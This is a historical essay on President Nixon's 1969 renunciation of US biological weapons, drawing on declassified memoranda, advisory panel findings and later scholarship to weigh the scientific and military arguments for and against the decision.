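# Expert assessments of biological weapons and the US renunciation of 1969

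## What did the United States give up in 1969?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, meaning living microorganisms that cause disease in people, animals or crops, and the means of delivering them. The country had worked on such weapons for more than 25 years. Nixon asked nothing of the Soviet Union or any other state in return. Scientists advising the government had argued that the weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear arms, and that the American programme could help weaker states acquire them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior American military officers, wanted to keep the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly continued its own programme.

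### The announcement

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) gave up any biological weapon that killed or incapacitated, and described germ warfare as having "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He was more exact in the written version of the same day, the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) in the Public Papers of the Presidents. He renounced the use of lethal biological agents and "all other methods of biological warfare", confined American research to defensive work such as immunisation, and reported that he had asked the Department of Defense what to do with the existing stocks.

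"All other methods" covers agents against crops, which the spoken remarks missed because these agents neither kill nor disable people. Strictly, Nixon renounced only the use of biological weapons. He did not explicitly forbid possessing them, and he did not order any destroyed that day. Disarmament followed from the limit on research, since a country that studies only defences has no reason to keep filled bombs. In July 1970, Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, sent the President a plan for destroying the stocks.

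The limit on research was a little looser than it sounded. Henry Kissinger, the President's national security adviser, sent the decisions to the agencies in a top-secret order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). It allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where the government needed it to work out a defence.

Nixon also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological warfare, which until then only Canada had supported, but he did not delay the American decision for it. He said an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints" would not take the country by surprise, because American intelligence would keep monitoring other states' programmes.

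Records of the day place the announcement in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, although some accounts place it at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), an introduction to a set of declassified papers, gives Fort Detrick as the location, citing *Germs*, a book by three New York Times journalists. The photographer's log, held by the Nixon Library, lists Nixon, Kissinger and the press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, in the Roosevelt Room for the announcement. The library also holds a recording of the briefing that Kissinger and Ziegler gave there. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, began his diary entry with "CBW day", short for chemical and biological warfare. He described a breakfast briefing for both parties, appointments with senators and a budget session, but mentioned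 no trip to Maryland.

### Biological, toxin and chemical weapons

A biological agent is alive and multiplies in its victim, so a small weight of it can infect people across hundreds of square miles, but they fall ill only after an incubation period. Most chemical agents are fast-acting poisons, and an attacker has to put far more of them on the target. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), which the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group prepared for Nixon's review, concluded that biological weapons were generally of no use where a commander needed quick results, and that their effects were difficult to confine to a chosen area. Soldiers could also protect themselves more easily against biological agents than against chemical ones. Protection against chemicals takes cumbersome clothing as well as a mask, as the National Security Council staff noted in *U.S.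 Policy on CW–BW*, a summary from October 1969.

Toxins share features with both biological and chemical agents. A toxin is a poison that a living organism makes, such as the botulinum toxin of the bacterium that causes botulism, but it is not alive and cannot multiply. In principle, chemists can also synthesise it. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, defined biological agents by their ability to replicate and so counted toxins as chemicals.

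Officials also distinguished, across all these classes, between lethal agents and incapacitating agents, which are meant to disable people temporarily. The National Security Council staff put the expected death rate from an incapacitating chemical at under 2 per cent. But the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group conceded that an enemy under attack might see no difference between the two types.

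Nixon's decisions treated the classes very differently. The biological and toxin agents below come from *Biological warfare*, a review by the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2000), except for the crop disease, which comes from the National Security Council staff's summary.

| Class | American holdings in the late 1960s | Outcome on 25 November 1969 |
|---|---|---|
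| Lethal biological agents | Anthrax and tularemia bacteria | Renunciation |
| Incapacitating biological agents | The microbes of brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis | Renunciation |
| Anti-crop biological agents | Wheat rust | Renunciation |
| Toxins | Botulinum toxin (lethal), staphylococcal enterotoxin B (incapacitating) | No mention; renunciation in February 1970 |
| Lethal chemical weapons | About 30,000 tons of mustard and nerve agents | Retention, with a promise of no first use |
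| Incapacitating chemical weapons | BZ, a hallucinogen | Retention, with a new promise of no first use |
| Tear gas and herbicides | In use in Vietnam | No change |

Nixon ended the offensive biological programme but kept the chemical one. In Decision Memorandum 35, Kissinger gave the chemical programme the task of deterring other countries' chemical weapons and retaliating if deterrence failed. He also let the overseas stockpiles remain, except those on Okinawa. Wampler's introduction is therefore mistaken in citing the memorandum as evidence that Nixon ended both programmes. Officials were still working from the same policy when they reviewed it some years later. In *Response to NSSM 192 United States Chemical Weapons Posture*, the NSSM 192 Ad Hoc Group gave deterrence and retaliation as the two purposes of the chemical arsenal.

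### The programme

The American programme began in the Second World War. In 1941 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked the National Academy of Sciences whether biological warfare was feasible, and the academy answered that it was. President Roosevelt approved a programme in 1942, and the Army made its headquarters at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, a small airfield in Frederick, Maryland. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, a chapter by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji in an Army medical textbook, puts the staff there in 1943 at about 3,800 soldiers and 100 civilians. In the spring of 1944 Winston Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 anthrax bombs, to use against Germany if Hitler used germ warfare first. The Army built a plant in Indiana for this purpose, but it had not reached full production when the war ended.

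Japan's Unit 731, in occupied Manchuria, tested bacteria on prisoners, and in 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns. American intelligence officers later gave the unit's founder, Shiro Ishii, immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group nevertheless told the President in 1969 that no country was known to have used biological agents in modern war.

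After 1945 the American effort shrank to research until the Korean War revived it. In 1951 the Air Force received a bomb for spreading crop disease, the first biological weapon the United States produced in peacetime. By the mid-1950s a new plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas was producing brucellosis and tularemia bacteria. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes the complex that the Army Chemical Corps ran by the late 1960s, which had three main sites. Scientists at Fort Detrick did the research and development, and crews tested agents in the open air at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Workers at Pine Bluff grew the agents and loaded them into bomblets, bombs and spray tanks.

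The size of the arsenal depends on what one counts. Tucker, in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, described large volumes of agent in munitions, kept in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group described a smaller arsenal. It reported no large inventory of dried agent for use against people, only eight aircraft spray devices, and no missiles ready to carry biological warheads, though there was an approved warhead design for the Sergeant missile. It also counted two incapacitating biological agents in stock, while Tucker counted three. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the Group's statement about inventory covers only powders and much of the stock could have been liquid. But the inventory that Laird attached to his destruction plan included only 220 pounds of anthrax. The toxin stock was also small by military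 standards, with 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal toxin.

Living agents also die in storage, so the Army had to keep replacing them. It needed 16 tons of new wheat rust a year, which cost $800,000, just over half of the $1.5 million the government spent annually on replenishment. Officials suspended replenishment in August 1969, pending the President's decision. The whole biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, including $29.4 million for research, development and testing and $5.5 million for maintaining the production plant. The chemical programme, including tear gas and herbicides, was due to receive $172 million in the 1970 budget.

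On these figures, the ability to make more biological weapons was a bigger part of what Nixon gave up than the stockpile itself. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group estimated that without a plant kept ready, the United States would need two to three years to produce biological agents in militarily significant quantities. Officials who wanted to keep the weapons pointed out that warning of an attack was unlikely to come that far ahead.

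### What the weapons were for

Franz and colleagues write that the programme's early purpose was deterrence, with retaliation if deterrence failed. The Basic National Security Policy of August 1959, adopted by President Eisenhower's government as general guidance, was less restrained. It committed the country to be ready to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they would "enhance the military effectiveness of the armed forces", if the President so decided, even if an enemy had not used such weapons first. President Kennedy's government rescinded the policy in January 1963 and did not replace it with comparable presidential guidance.

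In November 1966 the Secretary of Defense proposed a narrower rule in a letter to the Secretary of State, under which the President did not expect to authorise the use of lethal agents before another nation used them, but might authorise incapacitating ones "in certain situations of national urgency". The National Security Council staff found much the same position three years later. The United States had clearly renounced the first use of lethal biological agents and held them for deterrence and retaliation. Its policy on incapacitating and anti-crop agents was "uncertain and undefined", and it had kept the option of using them first if the President agreed.

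Even the requirement for presidential approval came from the Defense Department's own rules, not from a presidential directive. Nixon blamed a habit of silence, recalling that during his eight years on the National Security Council under Eisenhower, questions about what the United States and other countries possessed had been "really considered taboo".

In 1969 the United States gave up lethal biological weapons, which the government had already said it would use only in retaliation. It also gave up the freedom to strike first with diseases that disabled soldiers or destroyed crops, though no President had publicly claimed that freedom.

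### One subject in the public mind

Few people outside government made these distinctions. Officials, journalists and diplomats all spoke of "CBW", and the same Army corps ran both programmes. Most of the events that made the subject controversial in the late 1960s involved chemicals. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway went wrong and killed some 3,000 sheep grazing to the north. Moving and storing chemical munitions also caused disputes, but the main controversy was over American forces' large-scale use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Communist governments had accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea in the early 1950s, but Soviet documents released much later suggest that the charge was fabricated.

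At the disarmament talks in Geneva, the Soviet Union and most other members objected to treating biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. In September 1969 the Soviet government proposed a single treaty to ban the development, production and possession of both.

In the summer of 1969 Laird told his staff to stop using a common label for chemical and biological warfare. He thought the label did harm because it lumped together a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme, according to the summary of the meeting in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The first item in Decision Memorandum 35 later abolished the term. The separation was useful to the Pentagon because it allowed the government to give up one class of weapon without casting doubt on its right to the other.

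International law had also treated chemical and biological weapons together since 1925. In the Geneva Protocol of that year, states agreed not to use "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war and extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". By late 1969 the Protocol had 84 parties, including the Soviet Union and China. The United States had signed it in 1925 but never ratified it, and Japan was the only other major state that was not a party. On 25 November Nixon said that he would ask the Senate to consent to ratification.

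The Vietnam War complicated ratification because many governments read "other gases" in the Protocol to include tear gas. The State Department held that the Protocol allowed tear gas only for humanitarian purposes, such as sparing civilians when enemy troops were hiding among them, but the Defense Department accepted no such limit. Nixon decided to submit the Protocol with a statement that the United States did not interpret it as covering herbicides or the kinds of tear gas police commonly used.

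The Protocol was narrow. Thirty-nine states had attached reservations or declarations to their ratifications, most commonly keeping the right to retaliate in kind if an enemy broke the ban, so in practice it was a promise not to use the weapons first. It also banned only their use. Parties could still research, produce and stockpile them, and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group assured Nixon that ratification would restrict none of these activities. Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff could have continued their offensive work under the Protocol, but Nixon ended that work with his separate decision on biological weapons.

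## Why did scientific advisers judge biological weapons unreliable?

The most direct advice to close down the offensive work at Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff came from the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), whose scientists, mostly from universities and industry, advised the White House. Ivan Bennett, a physician who directed the New York University Medical Center, chaired its panel on biological and chemical warfare. The members included the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, and the IBM physicist Richard Garwin. In a letter to Meselson after Nixon's announcement, Bennett wrote that the panel served partly to convey the opinions of scientists at large on national policy.

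The panel finished its study in the summer of 1969. It recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop procuring material for it, destroy existing stocks and keep none in future. On 22 October DuBridge, the science adviser, endorsed these recommendations in a top-secret memorandum to Kissinger. According to Wampler, DuBridge also urged the government to finish its policy review quickly and, if the President ended the programme, to publicise the decision widely. He thought the lack of a consistent policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" among the public.

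The scientists accepted that biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people. They questioned the weapons' military utility, meaning what they would add to a state's existing forces for striking first, deterring an attack or retaliating. To meet that standard, a weapon must produce a useful result at a time and place its owner can predict, and do something the owner's other weapons cannot.

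### The panel's case

The panel's first objection was that biological weapons act slowly. Infected soldiers can keep fighting, and missile crews can still launch, until the incubation period ends. An army trying to capture a bridge gains little if the defenders don't fall ill until the following week. The defenders can also use that time to retaliate, possibly with a worse weapon.

The area of effect was uncertain too. The weather determines where a living agent travels after release into the open air and affects how much of it survives. The result also depends on whom it reaches, since some populations are far more susceptible to a disease than others. Planners therefore could not confidently predict how much of a target an attack would cover, or promise a neighbouring ally that it would be spared.

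Storage added to the uncertainty because the agents died over time. Replacing them cost little by Pentagon standards, but a commander who needed to use an ageing bomb would not know how strong it still was.

These defects made biological weapons of little use on a battlefield, where armies fight at close quarters and attackers may soon have to cross ground they have just contaminated. The remaining targets were cities, farmland and whole populations, all large and far behind the front. But the United States could already destroy such targets in under an hour with its more than one thousand nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles, so even a biological weapon that worked perfectly would have been redundant.

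The panel also worried that a government could make peace with its enemy and still have to deal with a disease introduced as a weapon, perhaps in territory its own soldiers were occupying. The disease might establish itself in an animal reservoir, a population of wild or domestic animals in which the infection persists and from which it can return to people. It might also mutate into a form against which existing vaccines or drugs gave less protection.

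Engineering could answer some of these objections better than others. Better preparation might have lengthened storage life, and enough testing might have narrowed the uncertainty about the area a weapon would cover. The Joint Chiefs, who relied on the results of large field trials, thought that testing had already done so. But no amount of testing would eliminate the incubation period, and the size of the nuclear arsenal made biological weapons redundant however well they worked. Nobody could quantify the danger of animal reservoirs or mutation, which was a reason for caution more than a finding about performance.

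Other scientists and lawyers reached a similar view that summer. On 25 July 1969 the Salk Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought together 29 people, including biologists, chemists, physicists, international lawyers and disarmament experts, to discuss chemical and biological warfare for a day. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, reported the group's views in a letter to Kissinger. The group thought that uncertainties in developing, delivering, detecting and protecting against biological agents probably minimised the need for them. It also judged that the agents would "add nothing to our nuclear deterrent".

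The same people were more tolerant of chemical weapons, so their verdict on biological weapons did not come from a general dislike of poison and disease in war. They recognised that a limited chemical deterrent in Europe might appear reasonable while the Soviet Union had a chemical stockpile, and that chemicals might offer an acceptable middle ground in a future land war. But Doty and Meselson chaired the meeting together, so its verdict was hardly independent confirmation of the panel's study. The participants were also very interested in a proposal by James Russell Wiggins, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States announce a unilateral ban on using, making, stockpiling and even researching biological weapons, while keeping the option of answering a biological attack by any other means.

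### "No clearly defined military utility"

Nixon had used National Security Study Memorandum 59 in May to order the government's own review of chemical and biological policy, and by October it was nearly complete. The National Security Council staff condensed the review into ten pages for the 30 October meeting of the Review Group, a committee of senior officials who examined papers before the full Council saw them.

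The staff described biological agents as relatively uncontrollable, because their effects "cannot be confidently confined, even in a large target area". They also described the agents as relatively unreliable, because their effects were hard to predict. An agent could have either fault without the other. It might stay inside the target area but disable an unpredictable share of the people there, or it might disable nearly everyone there and then drift across a border.

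The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility" because of the unreliability and lack of control just described, and because the weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear exchange. The staff also pointed to the time a government would lose in detecting an attack, delivering a counterattack and infecting the target population. These reasons all match points in the panel's case. The staff left out animal reservoirs and mutation, so the official finding rested only on military grounds and did not depend on the panel's ecological fears.

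The staff cautiously wrote that the weapons lacked a clearly defined use, without claiming to have proved that they could never have one. They called lethal biological agents "strategic, purely anti-population weapons", a description that includes a target but no military purpose for attacking it.

The staff assessed incapacitating agents separately and slightly less negatively. They saw no basic deterrent function in these agents and no apparent value for retaliation, since the threat of a temporary illness would be unlikely to stop an enemy contemplating a lethal attack. They allowed one possible exception: the United States might gain a significant advantage by using incapacitating agents first against an enemy who was unprepared, undefended and unable to escalate. The staff had "third world" countries in mind. The government would have to adopt a policy of first use to gain this advantage,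 and the staff expected that keeping even this limited capability would do considerable political harm.

The staff likewise found that incapacitating chemicals had no apparent value for retaliation and might give an advantage only against weak opponents. Someone put a handwritten question mark beside the end of that passage on the surviving copy, so at least one reader doubted the reasoning.

The staff described anti-crop agents as weapons that might starve a population and ruin an economy, and placed them among the means a state would use only in all-out war against an enemy's people. A government ready to starve another country would presumably be using nuclear weapons as well, so a ruined harvest would add little to the destruction. This objection had little to do with whether the agents worked.

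Whether biological weapons were useful also depended on what the United States needed to deter. The staff knew of no nation that considered biological warfare a vital or even an important part of its security. They called a Soviet biological attack during or after a nuclear exchange a "credible but tenuous threat". A secret attack on American civilians was possible and could kill large numbers, but the victims would probably never identify the attacker, so a stock of American biological weapons would give no protection against it. The staff thought that public health measures, and perhaps better warning devices, were the only useful response.

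The assessment was weakest on whether other countries had a serious interest in biological weapons. The staff knew of none that did, but they conceded that intelligence on these weapons was "necessarily very limited", so this was poor evidence that none existed. The argument that nuclear weapons made biological weapons redundant did not depend on that intelligence. Even if the Soviet Union had a large secret arsenal, American nuclear weapons could still threaten the country with destruction, although they could not prevent the disease a biological attack would cause.

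The staff judged lethal chemicals differently from biological weapons because chemical retaliation could take effect quickly. An army under chemical attack has to wear masks and heavy clothing, which slow it down. If it replies with chemicals, the attackers have to wear them too, and within hours both sides are slowed. The staff reported this as the basic rationale for a chemical stockpile, but noted that its supporters had not shown how likely a war with chemical but no nuclear weapons was. Biological retaliation could not restore the balance, because the fighting might be over before anyone fell ill.

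The staff judged the value of a full biological capability "highly doubtful at best", whether for first use, deterrence or retaliation in kind. For the meeting, the *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* treated biological warfare as the first of three basic issues and also described its value for deterrence and retaliation as doubtful. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured limiting American work to defensive research.

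### A timetable of retaliation in kind

The main purpose the government still claimed for its lethal biological agents was retaliation in kind, which meant answering an attack with the same class of weapon. The staff objected that such retaliation "could not be timely or effective".

Suppose an enemy secretly spreads a disease among American forces. Nothing happens until people fall ill and doctors notice too many patients for a natural outbreak. Laboratories then have to identify the disease, intelligence officers have to decide who released it, and the President has to authorise a reply. Crews load and deliver the weapons, but the enemy's soldiers carry on as usual until their own incubation period ends. DuBridge put this last wait at up to two weeks. The other intervals in the table are illustrative and do not come from any document of 1969.

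| Step | Reply with biological weapons | Reply with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the outbreak | 4 days | 4 days |
| Identify the disease and the attacker | 3 days | 3 days |
| Decide | 1 day | 1 day |
| Deliver | 1 day | Under an hour |
| Wait for the effect | Up to 14 days (DuBridge) | None |
| Total | Up to 23 days | About 8 days |

The first eight days are the same in both columns because they depend on the kind of attack the enemy made. The choice of weapon for the reply affects only delivery and the wait for illness, which together take up to 15 days for a biological reply and less than an hour for a nuclear one. If the first attack had been nuclear, the American government would have known of it within minutes, and the whole nuclear sequence might have taken less than a day.

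The order would stay the same even if the figures changed considerably. With a disease that struck in three days, the biological reply would take 12 days, four more than the nuclear one. It could also take much longer than the time given in the table. The staff estimated that, without advance warning, chemical munitions stored in the continental United States would arrive about 14 days late for a war in Europe. If biological munitions from Arkansas took as long, the total would rise to 36 days.

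During those weeks the enemy would be expecting retaliation. A government that starts a biological war knows which disease it has used and has had months to prepare masks, vaccines and hospitals. The staff thought that retaliation in kind would probably achieve no military objective, even if it infected people, because the enemy would have had so long to prepare and defend itself.

The delay also weakens deterrence, though less directly. A threat that would take weeks to carry out can still deter an enemy who believes it and fears the result. Defenders of the stockpile could reasonably say that three weeks is not long for a government deciding whether to risk a plague among its own people. The advisers answered that the same government already risked nuclear destruction. That answer held only if the enemy believed an American President would use nuclear weapons in reply to an outbreak of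 disease, perhaps one that killed few people or whose origin was in dispute. Nuclear weapons were fast and certain in their effects, but the threat to use them was less believable as a response to smaller attacks.

### Civilian populations

While the American panel worked, an international group examined what the weapons would do to ordinary people. UN Secretary-General U Thant appointed its 14 experts in response to a General Assembly resolution. They included Bennett; Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser; and O. A. Reutov, a chemist at Moscow State University. The experts served in a personal capacity, met in three sessions between January and June 1969, and agreed on every conclusion.

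The United Nations expert report *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) warned that large-scale use could cause an enormous loss of human life, and that no one could predict how long the effects would last or what they would do to society and the environment. It said the danger would apply as much to the country that used the weapons first, whatever protective measures it had taken, as to the country it attacked. This is a stronger claim than that of the National Security Council staff, who wrote that an attacker could not confine the effects to a target.

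The World Health Organization gave the group technical help and published its own consultants' findings in *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1970). The consultants regarded the weapons as a special threat to civilians because they are often indiscriminate and their effects can extend far beyond a military target. A large attack could produce more patients than any health service could treat. In one of their scenarios, a single attack on a city of 500,000 people caused about 95,000 deaths. But the consultants stressed how uncertain any such estimate was, since weather, the health of the population and the behaviour of the disease would all affect the result.

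Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had thus accepted one of the PSAC panel's main premises, that the effects were unpredictable. The two groups agreed partly because Bennett, who led the American panel, also sat on the international one. The international group also had a different purpose. U Thant hoped its work would become a basis for political and legal action, and the experts hoped an "aroused public" would demand the elimination of the weapons. They assessed chemical and biological weapons together and concentrated on large-scale use. Their conclusions are good evidence about the danger to civilians, but they do not settle whether an American general would have found the weapons useful.

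### Destructive and still of little use

An adviser can, without contradiction, warn that a weapon could kill 95,000 people and tell a government that it has little military utility. The death toll reflects the weapon's destructiveness, which is the harm it can do when an attack succeeds. Its military utility depends on how reliably it produces a result its owner wants, and on how much of that result the owner could have obtained without it.

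Reliability can matter more than average effect. Suppose two weapons each disable an average of 5,000 soldiers in a garrison of 10,000. The first disables between 4,500 and 5,500 every time, while the second disables the whole garrison half the time and nobody the other half. A commander who needs at least 4,000 defenders disabled before his troops advance can always rely on the first weapon. With the second, his troops would face the full garrison half the time. If the second weapon is biological, he also has to wait days to learn whether it worked.

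The value of a biological weapon can depend just as much on what other weapons a country has. Suppose that nuclear missiles would destroy 95 of an enemy's 100 most important targets. A biological weapon that could destroy all 100 by itself would add five at most, and fewer if it failed against some of those five. U Thant had described nuclear weapons as several orders of magnitude more destructive than chemical and biological ones. The advisers' argument holds even if the difference is smaller, as long as the nuclear force can already do most of the damage that any government could want to threaten.

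Some of the properties that made biological weapons dangerous also made them militarily poor. A living agent can reach people far from the point of attack, so it can threaten a whole city but is hard to direct at a regiment. An infection that persists in animals may go on killing people for years after the deaths could serve any military purpose. A larger or more infectious weapon would have increased the expected number of victims without giving a commander more control over who they were.

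The advisers' conclusion applied to the United States as it was in 1969, with a vast nuclear arsenal and strong conventional forces. A government with neither would have weaker alternatives to biological weapons, and it might tolerate considerable unreliability for a cheap means of threatening a city. Meselson made that difference central to his case against the American programme.

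## Did the Pentagon's field trials contradict the advisers?

By 1969 the armed forces had been releasing microbes in the open air for almost 20 years to test how biological weapons would perform, and the results were better than the advisers' language suggested. American and British scientists ran large trials on land and at sea. In some, crews released a simulant, a microbe they believed to be harmless, and measured how it spread. In others they exposed thousands of mice, guinea pigs and monkeys to agents that caused disease. In 1962 the Pentagon gave much of this work to a new headquarters in Utah, the Deseret Test Center, which served all the armed forces under Project 112. Planners wanted to know what an American attack could achieve and how vulnerable American ships, bases and cities were to an enemy attack. Teams staged mock attacks with simulants in the New York subway and at Washington's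 National Airport, according to the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, whom Wampler quotes.

The best case against the advisers rests on the trials. Jonathan Tucker, in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, wrote that a 1964 series in the Pacific had shown that attacks on the populations of whole cities were feasible. He argued that the agents' behaviour was "fairly predictable" under a wide range of conditions, and that Nixon's public reasons for giving up the weapons were "demonstrably false".

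Tucker was reviewing *The Biology of Doom*, Ed Regis's history of the American programme. Regis agreed that biological weapons were efficient killers but thought them "exceedingly poor weapons" because they are silent, invisible and slow, and so make no display of force that might compel an enemy to surrender. Tucker found this unconvincing, since an unseen disease might frighten an enemy more than an explosion would. He pointed out that veterans of the 1991 Gulf War remembered the threat of an Iraqi biological attack as one of the most stressful parts of the war.

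Regis and Tucker could accept the same trial results and still disagree about the weapons because the argument mixed up three questions: whether the weapons would infect the people they reached, whether a commander could control who those people were and when they fell ill, and whether the United States needed the weapons. The trials were strong evidence that the weapons would infect people and partial evidence about control. They had no bearing on need, which depended on whether the country already had better weapons.

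### What the trials could measure

Researchers could use simulants to measure where a cloud of microbes went and how much of it arrived, but not how many people it would make ill. They could infect animals, but people may be more or less susceptible than monkeys. The programme also tested a few non-lethal agents on human volunteers, including Seventh-day Adventist soldiers whom researchers exposed to Q fever in Utah, but it could not do the same with lethal agents. Any estimate of how many people an attack would kill therefore combined good measurements of how the agent spread with an educated guess about how susceptible people were to it.

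This may be why a White House scientist still complained about a lack of evidence after so much testing. In the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Vincent McRae of the Office of Science and Technology said on 30 October 1969 that there was little data for judging how effective biological weapons would be, even against a small island. He called the likely degree of incapacity ambiguous, and he expected soldiers to choose the weapons only in rare circumstances because of the incubation period and the uncertain human response. Henry Loomis of the United States Information Agency, however, had the impression that experiments in America had shown the weapons could be extremely effective in some settings.

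When the advisers or Nixon suggested that an attack might start an uncontrollable epidemic, they had weaker grounds. Tucker called global plagues a red herring, because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. The officials at the October meeting do not seem to have had this clearly in mind. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to Eastern Europe. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, replied that the population could be prepared, but did not mention that the American agents were not contagious. Later McRae said that chemical incapacitating agents had an advantage over biological ones because they were not contagious, and nobody corrected him.

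Tucker's point does not refute the PSAC panel's worry about animal reservoirs. Brucellosis, Q fever and tularemia infect animals in nature, and mosquitoes carry Venezuelan equine encephalitis between horses and people. But this danger is local and uncertain, well short of the "global epidemics" in Nixon's statement. Nixon was also renouncing a whole class of weapons, including contagious diseases that the Army did not stock.

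### Two Pentagon papers

In 1969, one Pentagon paper described biological weapons as reliable and controllable, but the Defense Department's Office of Systems Analysis concluded the opposite. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had built up the office's largely civilian staff to check what the armed services asked for against its purpose and cost.

Both sides could have read the trials correctly and still reached different conclusions, because a weapon can be reliable for one task and unreliable for another. Suppose, using invented figures, that the results imply an attack would infect between 40 and 70 per cent of the people in its path. A planner who wants to threaten a city can fairly call that reliable, because even 40 per cent would be a catastrophe. An officer who has to storm a defended town can't, because he needs to know whether 30 or 60 per cent of the defenders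 will still be fit to fight, and on which day.

The word "controllable" is harder to defend. The trials had made the movement of a cloud more predictable, but control requires more than prediction. Testers could postpone a release in bad weather, while a government responding to an attack would have less freedom to wait. And no trial could show a commander how to spare civilians living among his targets.

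By late October the Pentagon's civilian leaders had sided with the sceptics, so the Joint Chiefs disagreed with their own superiors as well as with the scientists.

### Deterrence and flexible response

At the October meeting, Vannoy confirmed that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a full capability, which Kissinger defined as lethal agents for deterrence and retaliation, with an option for first use. The Joint Chiefs had already circulated changes to the interagency paper because they thought it did not balance the arguments fairly. Richard Pedersen of the State Department said some of these changes would cause trouble for his department.

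Their main argument was deterrence. McNamara had accepted in a letter of November 1966, which the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group quoted, that a credible ability to use chemical and biological weapons "could deter their use by an enemy". The advisers replied that nuclear weapons already did this. In *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), Albert Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer who directed an Air Force centre for the study of unconventional weapons, called their reply a popular but insufficient reason for giving up the weapons. He asked whether the United States, with no means of answering in kind, would automatically escalate to nuclear war if an enemy used disease against American troops. He thought that chemical and biological weapons had provided a buffer between conventional and nuclear war.

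Mauroni's question is hardest to answer for small or disputed outbreaks. But a government without biological weapons could also respond with conventional bombing or with chemical weapons, which the United States kept. The National Security Council staff also reported an argument about chemical weapons that applies to biological ones: a threat of nuclear retaliation may be more credible when a country cannot retaliate in kind, because the enemy cannot expect a milder response. This argument is persuasive for a large attack in a war over Europe, but much less so for an illness in one garrison.

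The buffer would also have needed weapons that the United States did not have. Vannoy told the meeting that the country held "no militarily significant quantities" of lethal biological agents. Mauroni explains that the Army did have anthrax, but not enough for a major war against a Soviet invasion of West Germany. Discussing chemical weapons, Vannoy said that retaliation takes a larger stock than a first strike, because the enemy's attack will probably destroy some of it. By the same reasoning, the biological arsenal of 1969 was poorly suited to retaliation.

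Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union took the American threat seriously. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that Soviet planners expected NATO to use biological weapons in a war and were preparing for it. The group also judged that the Soviet Union's own vulnerabilities would strongly discourage it from starting biological warfare. The Joint Chiefs could cite this as evidence that deterrence was working. But Soviet preparations included protective equipment that might let troops keep operating, so biological retaliation would have mainly harmed civilians, whom American missiles already threatened.

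Vannoy's more original argument concerned flexible response, the policy of having a response ready at every level of violence. When Kissinger asked why the country would need biological weapons in a war in which it used nuclear ones, Vannoy said it would depend on how much destruction the government wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Presumably he meant that the United States would not want to flatten allied cities in order to free them. He added that under a strict nuclear arms control agreement, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability that it could not match.

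The argument mattered in practice because American and Soviet negotiators opened talks on limiting nuclear arms in Helsinki less than three weeks later. It is right that the advisers' case depended on a large nuclear arsenal, which made biological weapons redundant. Deep enough cuts would have reopened the question of whether biological weapons were needed. But the 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers and left each side able to destroy the other many times over.

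The European example has its own problems. To protect friendly civilians, the government would have had to vaccinate or treat millions of them in advance, which would have revealed to the Soviet Union which disease to expect. Timing was also a problem. Wampler recounts that General J. H. Rothschild, a retired head of the biological warfare programme, claimed in 1964 that spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union could stop a conventional attack on Western Europe. But brucellosis usually takes weeks to make people ill, and Mauroni cites estimates that Soviet forces planned to reach the French border within two weeks.

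### Rebuilding a lost capability

The Joint Chiefs also argued that closing the programme would be imprudent because rebuilding it would take two to three years. Pedersen tested this estimate at the meeting by asking whether ordinary medical or pharmaceutical factories could make the agents. Vannoy said they could not, because the work required special controls and packaging. When pressed about wartime, he conceded that converting commercial plants could shorten the delay, but he expected the delivery system to be as hard to develop as the agents.

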